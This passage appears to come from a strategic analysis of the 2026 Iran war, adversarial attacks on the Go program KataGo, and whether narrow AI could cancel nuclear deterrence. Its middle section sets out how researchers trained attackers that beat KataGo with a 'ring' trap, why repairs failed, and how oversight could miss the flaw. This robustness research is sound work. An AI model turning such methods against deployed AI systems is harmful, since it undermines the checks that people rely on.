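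Escorts can lower the risk, but they require many warships. By one estimate, seven or eight destroyers could protect three or four merchant ships a day. About 130 ships a day used the strait before the war.

### Mines that may not be there

Of Iran's weapons, mines required the least effort, because ships may avoid water that only might be mined. In March Iran had laid only a few dozen of its 2,000 to 6,000 mines, according to GB News' *US destroys 16 Iranian mine-laying boats*. The Americans had to search an entire channel before they could declare it safe. They spent months searching with divers, underwater drones and aircraft, and found more than 100 suspected mines. On 28 August Cooper announced that the international shipping lanes were clear, Janes reported.

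Two days later the United States bombed Larak Island, saying that Iran was using missiles to drop new mines. Iran also tried to lay mines with unmanned boats. American forces destroyed one boat on 29 November and another on 3 December.

In early December Iran was claiming almost daily that ships had struck mines. The United States insisted that the waterway had no mines, and independent monitors had trouble confirming Iran's claims, CBS News reported. Missiles or drones had probably hit some of the ships instead. The claims still helped Iran, because a captain cannot easily check them and would risk hitting a mine by trying.

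### Interceptors

Each missile or drone the defenders shoot down uses up an interceptor. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, while one of Iran's Shahed attack drones costs perhaps $20,000 to $50,000. The United States is far richer than Iran and can afford this imbalance for a long time. Production is a bigger problem, because factories cannot replace the best interceptors nearly as fast as a war uses them up.

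The Pentagon has not published how many interceptors it has left. CNN reported that in the twelve-day war of June 2025 American forces fired between 100 and 150 THAAD interceptors, which stop ballistic missiles at high altitude. That was about a quarter of the American stock, and the United States had bought only 11 the previous year. The 2026 war has lasted much longer. Froman gives no number, but he writes that it has depleted both Patriot and THAAD stocks and made it harder for the United States to defend its position in Asia.

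A shortage of these interceptors would make escalation more dangerous for the United States, because Iran can answer a new bombing campaign by firing at the Gulf states again. It would not directly expose tankers in the strait, since the interceptors mainly protect bases and cities.

### Two warnings

A weaker force had already used small boats and missiles against the American military in a 2002 war game set in the Gulf. The game, Millennium Challenge, was held that summer, cost about $250 million and involved some 13,500 people. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the forces of an unnamed Gulf state that resembled Iran or Iraq. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that the Americans could not intercept them. When an American fleet approached, he attacked it with missiles and swarms of small boats, sinking 16 ships in the simulation.

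The organisers refloated the fleet and restricted what Van Riper could do, and the American side won. He gave up his command in protest. Senior officers replied that they had wanted to test new ways of fighting over several weeks, which they could not do with a fleet sunk at the start. Critics of his victory have also said that the simulation let small boats carry missiles too heavy for them. The game was therefore poor evidence that Iran could sink an American fleet, and in 2026 Iran had far more success against merchant ships.

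The Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls much of Yemen, were a better guide. In November 2023 they began attacking ships in the Red Sea, saying they were acting in support of Gaza. They attacked more than 100 merchant ships in just over a year. American and European warships shot down most of what the Houthis fired, and the Houthis sank only two ships, seized one and killed four sailors. But more than half of the usual traffic went elsewhere, mostly around Africa.

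The United States then tried bombing, hitting more than 1,000 targets in Yemen between March and May 2025 at a cost of over a billion dollars. The campaign ended with a deal in which the Houthis promised not to attack American ships, but the promise did not cover ships linked to Israel. Two months later they sank two more merchant vessels.

Iran had a much stronger position than the Houthis because ships can avoid the Red Sea by sailing for an extra week or two, but they have no detour around Hormuz. Oil can bypass the strait overland through pipelines to the Red Sea, the Gulf of Oman and Turkey. Their combined capacity is about nine million barrels a day, compared with the roughly 20 million barrels a day of crude oil and refined products that the strait carried before the war.

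### How closed was it?

The closure was most effective at first. On 8 March the price of Brent crude, the international benchmark, passed $100 a barrel for the first time in four years, and later peaked at $126. Oil prices rose more in March than in any other month on record. In mid-August, after the truce had failed, traffic again came close to a standstill, according to *Hormuz traffic slows further after US threatens more economic pressure on Iran* (Saul, Stewart and Ali, 2026).

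Oil exports recovered in the autumn without a US-Iran deal. At the start of October, Kpler's *Hormuz reopening no longer hinges on a US-Iran deal* (2026) put crude flows near their pre-war level, though flows of refined products were still 50 per cent below theirs. American forces were guiding more tankers along the Omani side, and high freight rates made the risk worth taking for some owners. Exporters also switched to smaller tankers, which put less oil at risk in each crossing, according to International Business Times' *Oil Exports Through Hormuz Hit Wartime High Of 11.4 Million Barrels Daily* (2026).

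Iran responded by attacking more often. The record number of attacks in October was partly a sign that its control was slipping, since it had more ships to attack. Brent crude rose back above $100 a barrel on 7 October. Oil flow through the strait fell again in November and averaged 9.25 million barrels a day in the week to the 24th, 54 per cent of the pre-war level on the same measure, according to FleetLeaks' *Hormuz Strait Oil Throughput Falls to 54% of Prewar Levels* (2026).

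Whether the strait counts as closed depends on the measure. Reuters' *Gulf Oil Exports Edge Down in November* (2026) found the region's oil exports still above 80 per cent of their pre-war level, though that figure includes oil that does not pass through the strait. Schuler (2026) reported in *Gulf Oil Exports Recover as Hormuz Shipping Struggles* that ship traffic was roughly 65 per cent below normal. Oil can leave by pipeline and is valuable enough to justify a dangerous voyage, while container lines can skip the Gulf.

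The tracking service MarineTraffic recorded 107 crossings of the strait in the week to 29 November, fewer than on a normal day before the war. *Why are attacks intensifying in the Strait of Hormuz and what’s next?* (2026), an Al Jazeera article reprinted by Dominican Republic Post, reports this figure and a total of 150 incidents involving merchant ships since the war began. The true number of crossings must be higher, because many ships switch off their transponders to hide from Iran. The US military says it has guided more than 4,000 vessels out of the Gulf in recent months.

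By late 2026, Iran was no longer keeping most of the Gulf's oil off the market, but it was making the oil more expensive to move and forcing the United States to keep a large fleet there.

The United States was also blocking Iran's trade with its own blockade, and more efficiently. Strong navies are best at stopping ships on the open sea. After attacking the three tankers in September, CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East, pointed out that Iran had no means of defending them. Both sides have found it easier to stop the other's trade than to protect the ships they want to get through.

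### Two verdicts

Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, thinks the war's most significant outcome may be "the power of asymmetry". Iran knew it could not defeat the United States in battle, but with relatively few missiles, drones and mines, it turned the strait into a weapon against the world economy. He argues that if the war was meant to stop Iran from projecting power beyond its borders, it may have had the opposite effect.

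He gives other examples. The United States kept troops at thirteen bases in the region partly to protect its partners, but the bases have made those partners targets. Iranian strikes damaged some of the bases, and the United States withdrew some of its forces. It also removed its B-1 bombers from a base in England for fear of an attack. Higher fuel prices at home led Trump to let Russia sell millions of barrels of diesel, which helps Russia pay for its war in Ukraine.

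The American government points to the damage it has done to Iran's missile force, which is much smaller, and to its navy, which officials like to say is at the bottom of the sea. CENTCOM (2026) stated after the July strikes that the strait is a vital corridor and "Iran does not control it". On 3 December Trump called the American operation the best blockade in naval history. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that American operations will ensure Iran never gets nuclear weapons, according to Israel National News' *Hegseth* (2026).

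The two verdicts overlap more than they seem to. Froman accepts that the war achieved much of what Rubio and other officials first set out to do, but he doubts that those were the right things to measure. Turse (2026), in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump’s Failed Iran War Objectives*, is harsher and argues that none of Trump's own stated goals had been met by June. Trump promised more than Rubio did, so it is easier to show that he fell short.

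The government's case is weakest on the strait. A country without a navy still decides which ships can cross safely, and the United States has to keep fighting to restore what it had without fighting in February. Froman's case looks weaker in December than it did when he made it in October, because Iran has not obtained any of its seven conditions in a lasting form and more countries are learning to do without the strait. He did qualify his description of Iran's power over the world economy with "at least for now."

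The pressure on Trump fits Mack's theory of why strong states give up small wars, except that voters felt this war mainly through higher prices. Mack expected soldiers' deaths and conscription to turn the public against a war, but only 21 American service members had died by mid-October, and nobody had been conscripted. Trump's party suffered defeats in the midterm elections on 3 November, and both he and Vice President JD Vance acknowledged that the war had probably contributed, O'Connor reports. In early December Trump was still saying that the escorts could continue for as long as necessary.

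### What Iran lost

Iran's government has survived, but Ali Khamenei died on the first day of the war, and his son replaced him. In March, an Israeli air strike killed Alireza Tangsiri, the naval commander whom Israel held responsible for closing the strait. More than 1,000 Iranian civilians had died by October. Iran has lost most of its navy and many of its missiles and factories, and the blockade is reducing the oil exports that pay for what remains.

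The closure also hurt countries that had not attacked Iran. Iranian forces hit ships from Kuwait, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Most of the oil that used to leave through the strait went to Asia, and China, Iran's largest customer, got about a third of its oil that way. Even if the war ended soon, the Gulf states would have good reason to build more pipelines around the strait, which would make future closures less effective.

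Iran's greatest failure may have come before the war, when its threat to close the Strait of Hormuz did not prevent an attack. Trump's senior military advisers warned him that Iran might close the strait. He told his team that Iran would probably give in first, and that the American military could reopen the strait if Iran did close it. The threat turned out to be real and expensive, but it did not deter Trump because he did not believe it would cost much.

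A nuclear weapon is harder to dismiss in this way, because nobody would tell a president that the air force could undo the destruction of a city. Iran had stopped short of building one before the attacks of 2025 and 2026. A finished arsenal might have prevented both wars, as North Korea has concluded, but an open attempt to build one might only have led to an earlier attack. In early November, Iranian officials suggested that they might leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty if the United States or Israel launched another major attack.

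## How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

Iran could not counter American targeting software, so it attacked merchant ships, which the software did little to protect. A Go player cannot shift the contest in this way, because both players compete at the same task under the same rules. Even the best humans almost never beat the strongest programs without a handicap. But in 2022, researchers found a way for a very poor player to beat the best publicly available program almost every time. Their work is the clearest experiment so far on getting around a narrow AI tool that is superhuman at its task.

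### How KataGo learned

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones never move, but a player can capture a connected group of enemy stones by occupying all its liberties, the empty points next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo, which the programmer David Wu published in 2019, learned by playing about 57 million games against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates each side's chance of winning. Before each move, KataGo uses the network to search through possible continuations. Training then adjusts the network to suggest the moves this search favored and to predict who won. KataGo plays far better than any human even when it examines only a few hundred positions per move.

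### A million practice games

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program purely to beat KataGo. It practised against a frozen copy of KataGo, which did not learn from its defeats. The attacker could feed any position into KataGo's network and see the output, which helped it predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's internal settings. On the board it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

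The attacker first played an early, weak version of KataGo and moved on to stronger versions as it started winning. The first successful attack tricked KataGo into passing too soon, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. This attack worked only when KataGo looked ahead very little. After the researchers added a rule against early passing, the attacker lost all 1,000 of its next games. Training a new attacker against the patched version produced a different and much stronger attack.

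The new attack won 97 per cent of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games when it examined ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. Training the attacker took about a million practice games and 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. On a single graphics processor of the type the researchers used for comparison, training the attacker would take six years and training KataGo more than 43.

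The attacking program was bad at Go. A novice on the research team beat it, and it ranked as a beginner after more than 2,300 games on a public server. As in rock-paper-scissors, the attacker beat KataGo, KataGo would beat any amateur, and most amateurs could beat the attacker.

### The ring

The attack sets a trap that a human could easily avoid.

1. The attacker places a small group of stones that looks doomed.
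2. KataGo surrounds the group, and the surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The attacker gradually surrounds the ring from outside, sometimes over more than a hundred moves.
4. KataGo plays elsewhere instead of saving the ring. The attacker fills the ring's last liberties and captures it, which usually decides the game.

For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. Until the trap closes, KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the small group inside it.

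Wu suggested that the network evaluates a group by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring, the information comes back to where it started, so the network may count the same liberties several times and rate the ring as very safe. The ring shape does seem to be the problem. When the researchers broke a ring by changing the colour of one stone, which did not affect who was winning, many versions of KataGo gave a very different evaluation.

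Rings are rare in ordinary games, so KataGo had few chances to learn about them. It also trained only against copies of itself, which had the same blind spot.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the research team, studied the attacker's games and learned to set the trap without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program that was then the strongest on a popular Go server. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that lead would practically never lose to anyone.

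Other people have since used the trick against several other Go programs. The attacking program had learned to beat KataGo in particular, and without further practice it won only 6.1 per cent of its games against another program, Leela Zero, and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. Pelrine, who had understood the idea behind the trick, could beat Leela Zero as well.

Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for about three years and, as far as the researchers know, no one had exploited the ring. Finding a reliable method took a million games of deliberate practice, but a person could then learn it from game records.

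### Three attempts at repair

In December 2022 Wu began starting 0.08 per cent of KataGo's training games from ring positions. By the following May, the original attack lost all 400 games against a version of KataGo that examined 1,600 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired version, and it won 47 per cent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

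*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested Wu's repair, after he had added more positions, and two of the researchers' own defences. The first was nine rounds of training, in each of which they trained an attacker against KataGo and then KataGo against that attacker. The second was a new program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can compare distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's network builds up its view from small neighbourhoods, and Wu had suspected that this caused the trouble with rings.

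The table shows how often newly trained attacks beat each defence, by the number of positions the defender examined per move. The last column compares the computing power used to train the attacker with that used to train the defender.

| Defence | New attack | 512 positions | 4,096 positions | 65,536 positions | Attacker's computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu's repair, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – | 6% |
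| Wu's repair, December 2023 | Ring | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| Wu's repair, May 2024 | Ring | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, last of the series | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, separate attacker | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | – | – | 78% | 467% |

The 467 per cent figure is misleading, because the transformer program had trained only briefly and the figure includes the computing used for the original attack on KataGo. Adapting that attack to the transformer program took less computing than training that program did.

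The defences did help. Each version of KataGo from the nine rounds of training beat nearly all the earlier attacks, and the separate attacker almost stopped winning when KataGo looked further ahead. But the training also made KataGo worse at ordinary Go. The original version won 66 per cent of its games against the final one.

*Beyond the Board* (2024), the team's account for general readers, describes a "gift" attack that doesn't involve rings. KataGo lets the attacker capture two stones for no good reason, then tries to recapture. A rule against repeating an earlier position forbids this, so a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed dead survives. Wu suggested in a comment on *Beyond the Board* that the network had overgeneralised, since the same shape is harmless in most games and the rule almost never matters.

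Wu also explained that training on rings had not solved the problem because rings vary in size, number of liberties, the state of the group inside and many other ways, and the combinations are practically endless. A person sees the same trick each time, but KataGo learns to handle some versions and still fails at others, and an attacker needs to find only one that works.

Once someone has found an attack, blocking it takes relatively little computing. In the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that faster ways of finding attacks could help the defence, because KataGo could train against many more of them. They also suggest a defence that keeps learning while it plays, unlike the fixed versions of KataGo in these experiments.

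### Where things stand in late 2026

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests a network that combines the two designs. On 24 games from Wang and colleagues' work, the network cut the attack's probability of success from 70 to 24 per cent. This is a good result against a known attack, but the researchers did not train a new attacker against the network, and new attackers defeated the earlier repairs.

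*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still cites the 97 per cent result as an example of how vulnerable such programs are. It also presents a faster way to find situations where a program fails, one that does not require training an attacker. This method might supply the many attacks that Tseng and colleagues wanted for training.

The newest version of KataGo tested in these attack studies dates from May 2024. KataGo's developers were still releasing software for its shared training project in June 2025, so a current version may be harder to beat. Tseng and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that a current version is safe from a newly trained attacker, but they don't show how much training that attacker would need.

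### Practising for a war

The program trained to beat KataGo lost an enormous number of games during training. It didn't win consistently against versions of KataGo that looked ahead until about nine-tenths of the way through. Suppose an early version of a tactic works one time in 50. A program that tries it in 1,000 games will win about 20 and can build on those wins, but an army that tries it in 20 battles has a two-in-three chance of never seeing it work.

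Losing a game also did the attacker no harm. It gave up most of the board to build the trap, so it usually lost by a wide margin when the trap failed. A state that risked its army or its capital this way would probably not get another try.

Some weaker sides have been able to practise during a conflict. Iraqi insurgents faced American jammers every day and lost little when a bomb failed to explode, so they could keep changing the trigger until one worked. Hamas rehearsed its invasion in view of Israeli observers and could see that Israel did not reinforce the border. Practice is much harder against a secret tool that the stronger side is saving for one surprise attack, because the weaker side may not know what the tool can do until the war starts.

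Keeping a program secret does not fully protect it, though. FineArt, a Go program from the Chinese company Tencent, is not open to the public the way KataGo is, but people beat it with the ring trick too. A state might likewise practise on a commercial or stolen system and hope that similar training gave the secret one the same flaws. The attacking program's poor results against Leela Zero suggest that this would work much better if people understood why the trick succeeded, as is also true of attempts to deceive military sensors.

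People would normally supervise a military tool, but no one supervised KataGo. Tseng and colleagues judge that an amateur could virtually always make the right move against these attacks. But the amateur would have to take over at the right moment, because overruling KataGo at other times would usually make its play worse. KataGo's estimate of a 99 per cent chance of winning would not help the amateur spot that moment. An officer checking targets proposed by Maven faces a similar difficulty. But once an attack had succeeded, the officer's superiors could restrict the tool or stop using it, whereas the frozen KataGo kept losing to the same attack.

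These differences make it harder to find a hidden flaw in a military tool than in a Go program. But a state, unlike a Go player, can change the game. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested a simple form of this in small poker games, where an attacking program took away some of a trained player's moves. In one test, the attack lowered the player's average score from −0.13 to −1.89. Removing moves at random, which required no knowledge of the player's weaknesses, lowered it to −0.89, still more than two-fifths of the drop the attack caused.

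Those games were tiny, and the attacker had an advantage that real opponents rarely have. The Taliban had a similar one in Pakistan, because the border ruled out a large American ground pursuit. They could benefit from it without practising against American targeting systems, as could Iran when it moved the contest to shipping.

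## Whether narrow AI tools could cancel nuclear deterrence

To deter a stronger opponent, a state with nuclear weapons only needs some of them to survive an attack and reach their targets. It does not have to find a flaw in the opponent's AI tools, as Go players did with KataGo. If AI could take away its ability to retaliate, the stronger side could threaten a nuclear-armed state almost as freely as it threatened Iraq.

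### From superintelligence to narrow tools

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the boldest version of the claim that AI could cancel nuclear deterrence in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He compares a lead in AI to the coalition's lead over Iraq in 1991, which he puts at 20 to 30 years of military technology. He argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human experts in every field, would supply billions of automated scientists and engineers. They could do decades of weapons research so quickly that a lead of one to three years might be as decisive as the coalition's was. He thinks the leader could probably destroy even an opponent's nuclear forces before they were used.

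The Gulf War is poor evidence for that last step. The coalition could miss many Iraqi tanks and still win, but an attack that missed even a few nuclear missiles could be a disaster. The coalition also had trouble finding Iraq's mobile missile launchers, and a nuclear attacker would have to find launchers like these.

Most of Aschenbrenner's methods need general AI. He imagines mouse-sized drones sabotaging nuclear forces, robot factories making thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile, and inventions nobody has thought of yet. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) groups his view with others in a "dominance doctrine", which assumes that AI will take over AI research, so the leader will keep pulling further ahead. A state with only narrow tools would have neither these methods nor that growing lead. But Aschenbrenner also expects better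 analysis of sensor data to reveal submarines and mobile launchers. A narrow tool might do that, since picking a faint signal out of noise is a bounded task.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, expect nuclear deterrence to survive AI, and explain why in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* (Rodriguez, 2026). Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large AI lead could end it. He thinks cost has been the main protection for nuclear forces so far, and that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s.

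### The success rate an attacker needs

An attacker can defeat a second strike by destroying the weapons, by disabling the command system that would order their use, or by intercepting whatever is launched. For the first method, the survival formula used for North Korea also works in reverse. To have a chance C of destroying all of N launchers, an attacker must destroy each one with probability

p = C^(1/N).

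| Launchers | Success needed against each for a 95% chance of destroying all | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.5% | 1 in 195 |
| 50 | 99.9% | 1 in 975 |
| 300 | 99.98% | 1 in 5,850 |

Even then, the attacker would run a 5 per cent risk of retaliation.

Missile defence lowers these requirements. If each surviving launcher fires one missile and the defences stop nine in ten, the attacker can miss ten times as many launchers, so a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 50 launchers would be enough. Pimpale therefore treats the strike and the defences as parts of one plan, in which the defences intercept the missiles that surviving launchers fire.

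The calculation fails for submarines, because each one can carry as many as 200 warheads. If one submarine with 100 warheads escaped, defences with a 99 per cent chance of stopping each warhead would have only a 37 per cent chance of stopping them all.

### Submarines

Nuclear weapons are hardest to find when they are on submarines, which can hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Radar does not work through seawater, so navies mostly listen for submarines, but only low-pitched sound travels far, and the water distorts it. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other.

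An AI tool could combine data from sonar, magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls, and satellite radar that detects faint surface wakes. A signal too weak to notice in any one source might stand out when the tool compares them all. Radar detects wakes only in certain conditions and only from moving submarines. Pimpale would add satellite lidar, which measures distance with pulses of light, and says it could find even stationary submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather. That would be a large advance, since aircraft that map the seabed with lasers usually see only tens of metres down.

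Satellites would sight submarines only occasionally, so Pimpale wants underwater drones to follow each submarine after a sighting. This needs far fewer drones than watching the whole ocean. If a drone could hear a quiet submarine 10 kilometres away, covering 20 million square miles would take at least 165,000 drones on station at once, plus replacements for those recharging. But a drone that follows a submarine has to keep up with it, stay quiet and report the submarine's position through water that blocks radio.

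In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, which deals with AI built for specific tasks, Horowitz (2026) doubts that drones could reliably track submarines, because their size limits their power and physics limits their communications. British and Chinese submarines have to pass through known narrow waters, where a navy could place sensors in advance, but even there it would need better batteries and smaller electronics as well as better AI.

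The hunted side would also respond, perhaps by jamming sensors or playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China can keep their submarines near home, where their forces can protect them and attack foreign sensors. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was quite good at following Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt. Winter-Levy describes research by Austin Long and Brendan Green that found the American advantage was real but never great enough for a disarming strike.

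### Mobile launchers

A missile truck is easier to find than a submarine, and AI has already proved useful for this kind of search. The United States probably collects more satellite pictures and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so a program could learn to recognize them from the many photographs. A tool that shrank the search area from a province to a few valleys would greatly reduce the number of warheads an attacker needed.

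It would also have to keep track of the launcher until the warhead arrived. If a truck drives at speed v for time t after its last sighting, it could be anywhere in an area of up to

π(vt)².

A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could end up anywhere within an area of about 1,260 square kilometres during a missile's 30-minute flight. Pimpale points out that a submarine's missile on a low path could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, which would cut the area to 140 square kilometres. Roads and hills would reduce both areas by limiting where the launcher could drive. Doubling its speed would quadruple them, which explains why Winter-Levy counts faster trucks among the useful low-tech defences. Horowitz adds that the attacker loses more time passing the launcher's position to whoever will fire.

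A large group of radar satellites, which work at night and through cloud, might avoid the problem by never losing sight of the truck. The owner can respond with nets over roads, tunnels and decoys. Decoys can work even if they seldom fool the attacker. A tool that correctly recognised 99 per cent of real launchers would still have a 39 per cent chance of dismissing at least one of 50 as a fake. The attacker could bomb everything that looked like a launcher, but then every cheap decoy would use up a warhead. In a crisis the owner could also shoot down the satellites, though that might start the war.

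The 2026 war with Iran is a partial test. The attackers had AI tools and weeks to hunt for launchers, but they did not stop Iran from firing. A nuclear attacker would have only minutes or hours, and would have to sink the submarines and destroy the silos at the same time.

### Command and communications

An attacker could target the command system rather than the weapons, so that no one could order their use. AI might help the attacker track mobile command posts, target command aircraft or find weaknesses in computer networks. It would help little against the deepest bunkers, which lie 700 metres underground and could survive a direct nuclear hit even if the attacker knew where they were.

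The American nuclear command system contains more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars, command posts and radio networks. Nuclear states use different equipment and frequencies so that one failure does not disable everything. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, add that the weapons are simple, old-fashioned and not connected to any network, so nobody can hack them directly.

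Winter-Levy regards cyber operations as the most plausible way for AI to weaken command systems, but also the hardest to assess from outside. An attacker would need to keep access for a long time without being noticed, and a defender who discovered the intrusion could mistake it for the start of a nuclear attack. Pimpale thinks outright hacking of early-warning systems is unlikely and expects AI to confuse or delay them instead. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on the GreaterWrong forum, similarly predicts that an attack on command systems would gain the attacker minutes or hours to hunt for the remaining weapons.

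Some states have prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which they open if they conclude that Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, known in the West as Dead Hand, to get launch orders out if the leadership was dead, although accounts differ on how it worked. Goldstein and Salib expect more countries to consider such systems if they fear AI-assisted assassination. One version would launch missiles automatically unless someone sent it a coded message at regular intervals. This would make killing the leadership almost useless to an attacker, but a lost message could start a nuclear war.

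### Missile defence

Defending a country against a large nuclear attack means tracking perhaps hundreds of objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound and hitting them all in under 30 minutes. AI could predict their paths faster and might distinguish warheads from decoys. But it would need data on the decoys to learn the difference, and their owners keep that data secret. A country that knew others were watching its missile tests could also make its decoys behave misleadingly.

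Aschenbrenner mentions Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies reportedly stopped 99 per cent of about 300 missiles and drones. That interception rate was a success against conventional weapons, but at the same rate three of 300 nuclear warheads would get through.

Ground-based interceptors have little time to react. Interceptors in orbit could hit a missile soon after launch, before it releases its decoys, but at any moment most of them would be over the wrong part of the world. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 orbital interceptors to reliably stop a single Hwasong-18, a North Korean intercontinental missile. The same 1,600 could stop another missile later, but not ten launched together from the same area. Pimpale proposes "tens of thousands" of interceptors. By the essay's estimate, 50,000 could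 stop about 30 missiles launched together, which might be enough against North Korea but not against Russia.

Pimpale answers that AI will change the prices. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so every dollar spent on attack forces the defender to spend ten. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, the advantage would shift to the defender. For interceptors in orbit, however, the comparison should include all 1,600, which would cost $160 million even at the lower price. A modern intercontinental missile actually costs tens of millions of dollars, so the defender would still pay more, though perhaps not more than a rich country could afford.

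Even a nearly perfect missile defense would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross an ocean, and a desperate state might smuggle a weapon into a port.

### A figure that nobody can check

Even if an attacker had a tool that met the required standard, its leader would still need a reason to believe that it did. Lalwani asks what a president would do if advisers said an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. Acting on that claim would mean launching hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons in an operation that nobody had ever tried.

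If a method passes n independent tests without failing, its users can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. They would need about 2,900 successes in a row to show that it was good enough against 50 launchers, and about 17,500 for 300 launchers. They could rehearse against their own trucks and submarines, but the enemy would hide its own differently.

The attacker could test the tracking in peacetime by comparing the tool's reports with other intelligence, but only for launchers it already knew about. The opponent might also be saving decoys and hiding places for a war. Lalwani mentions an argument by RAND researcher Edward Geist that AI could help the hider plan such deceptions.

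A single unknown trick could defeat the tool against every launcher at once. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the opponent has such a trick, the attacker's chance of complete success is at most 90 per cent, however well the tool does against each launcher. The tool's confidence would not reveal the problem, just as KataGo's did not.

Some people think an attacker does not need to destroy every launcher. American nuclear policy has long included "damage limitation", which treats losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. A leader willing to let an average of five out of 300 launchers survive would need only 98.3 per cent success against each, instead of 99.98, which allows about 100 times as many failures. According to Winter-Levy, most academic specialists think that any realistic number of surviving launchers would do unbearable damage. Better sensors cannot settle this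 disagreement, because it is about how much damage a leader would accept.

Leaders may also refuse to attack for moral and political reasons. The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly in the 1940s to disarm the Soviet Union. Pimpale expects this restraint to weaken as missiles become more accurate, because smaller warheads could destroy silos with little fallout. He estimates that a whole strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of tens of millions. That is plausible for silos, which do not move. An attacker who knew only that a truck was somewhere within 140 square kilometres would need larger explosions or more of them, so keeping deaths that low also depends on nearly perfect tracking.

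### Price and time

The two sides agree on most of the steps in a disarming strike and disagree about what makes them difficult.

| Question | Winter-Levy and Lalwani | Pimpale |
|---|---|---|
| What has protected nuclear forces? | Physics, concealment and constant adaptation | Mainly the cost of enough sensors, missiles and interceptors |
| Who pays less for the next move? | Usually the side that is hiding | The attacker, once AI has cut its costs |
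| Can a state with weaker AI keep up? | Probably, often with simple measures | Only if it acts before the gap grows too large |

Pimpale cites the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, in support of his forecast of a tenfold saving. Research and development take 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration another 21 or 22 per cent. If AI did all of that work for nothing, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach a factor of ten, it would also have to remove at least two-thirds of the cost of production, which includes welding, assembly and materials. Pimpale's partial answer is that bought-in parts contain expensive engineering too. A star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost over $100,000 although its components may cost only a few thousand. Still, the accounts alone do not support a tenfold saving.

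It also stretches the meaning of a narrow tool, because AI that did most of the design, testing and paperwork for satellites, drones and interceptors would be close to a general engineer. A state could perhaps automate part of this work with many separate tools and people to connect them.

Pimpale considers whether the defender could build more weapons, interfere with the leader's AI programme or negotiate a treaty, but he does not discuss decoys or nets. This omission matters because he compares the cost of a new silo with the cost of destroying it, and a fake truck is much cheaper than a silo. Winter-Levy and Lalwani are more convincing, at least on mobile launchers, but Pimpale's argument is stronger for missile defence. Winter-Levy mentions an estimate of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a system that might stop North Korea's missiles. At a tenth of that price, it would cost $17.5 billion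 a year, which the United States could easily afford.

Timing could matter more than cost. Winter-Levy and Lalwani grant that if AI improved faster than other states could adapt, there might be dangerous periods when a first strike looked possible. A network of satellites or interceptors takes years to build, and other states can see it being built. Better software for analysing pictures a state already collects could appear suddenly, and its rivals might never notice. A narrow tool is therefore better suited to creating such a period in secret than the enormous projects Pimpale describes, although it could find only what the existing sensors had recorded.

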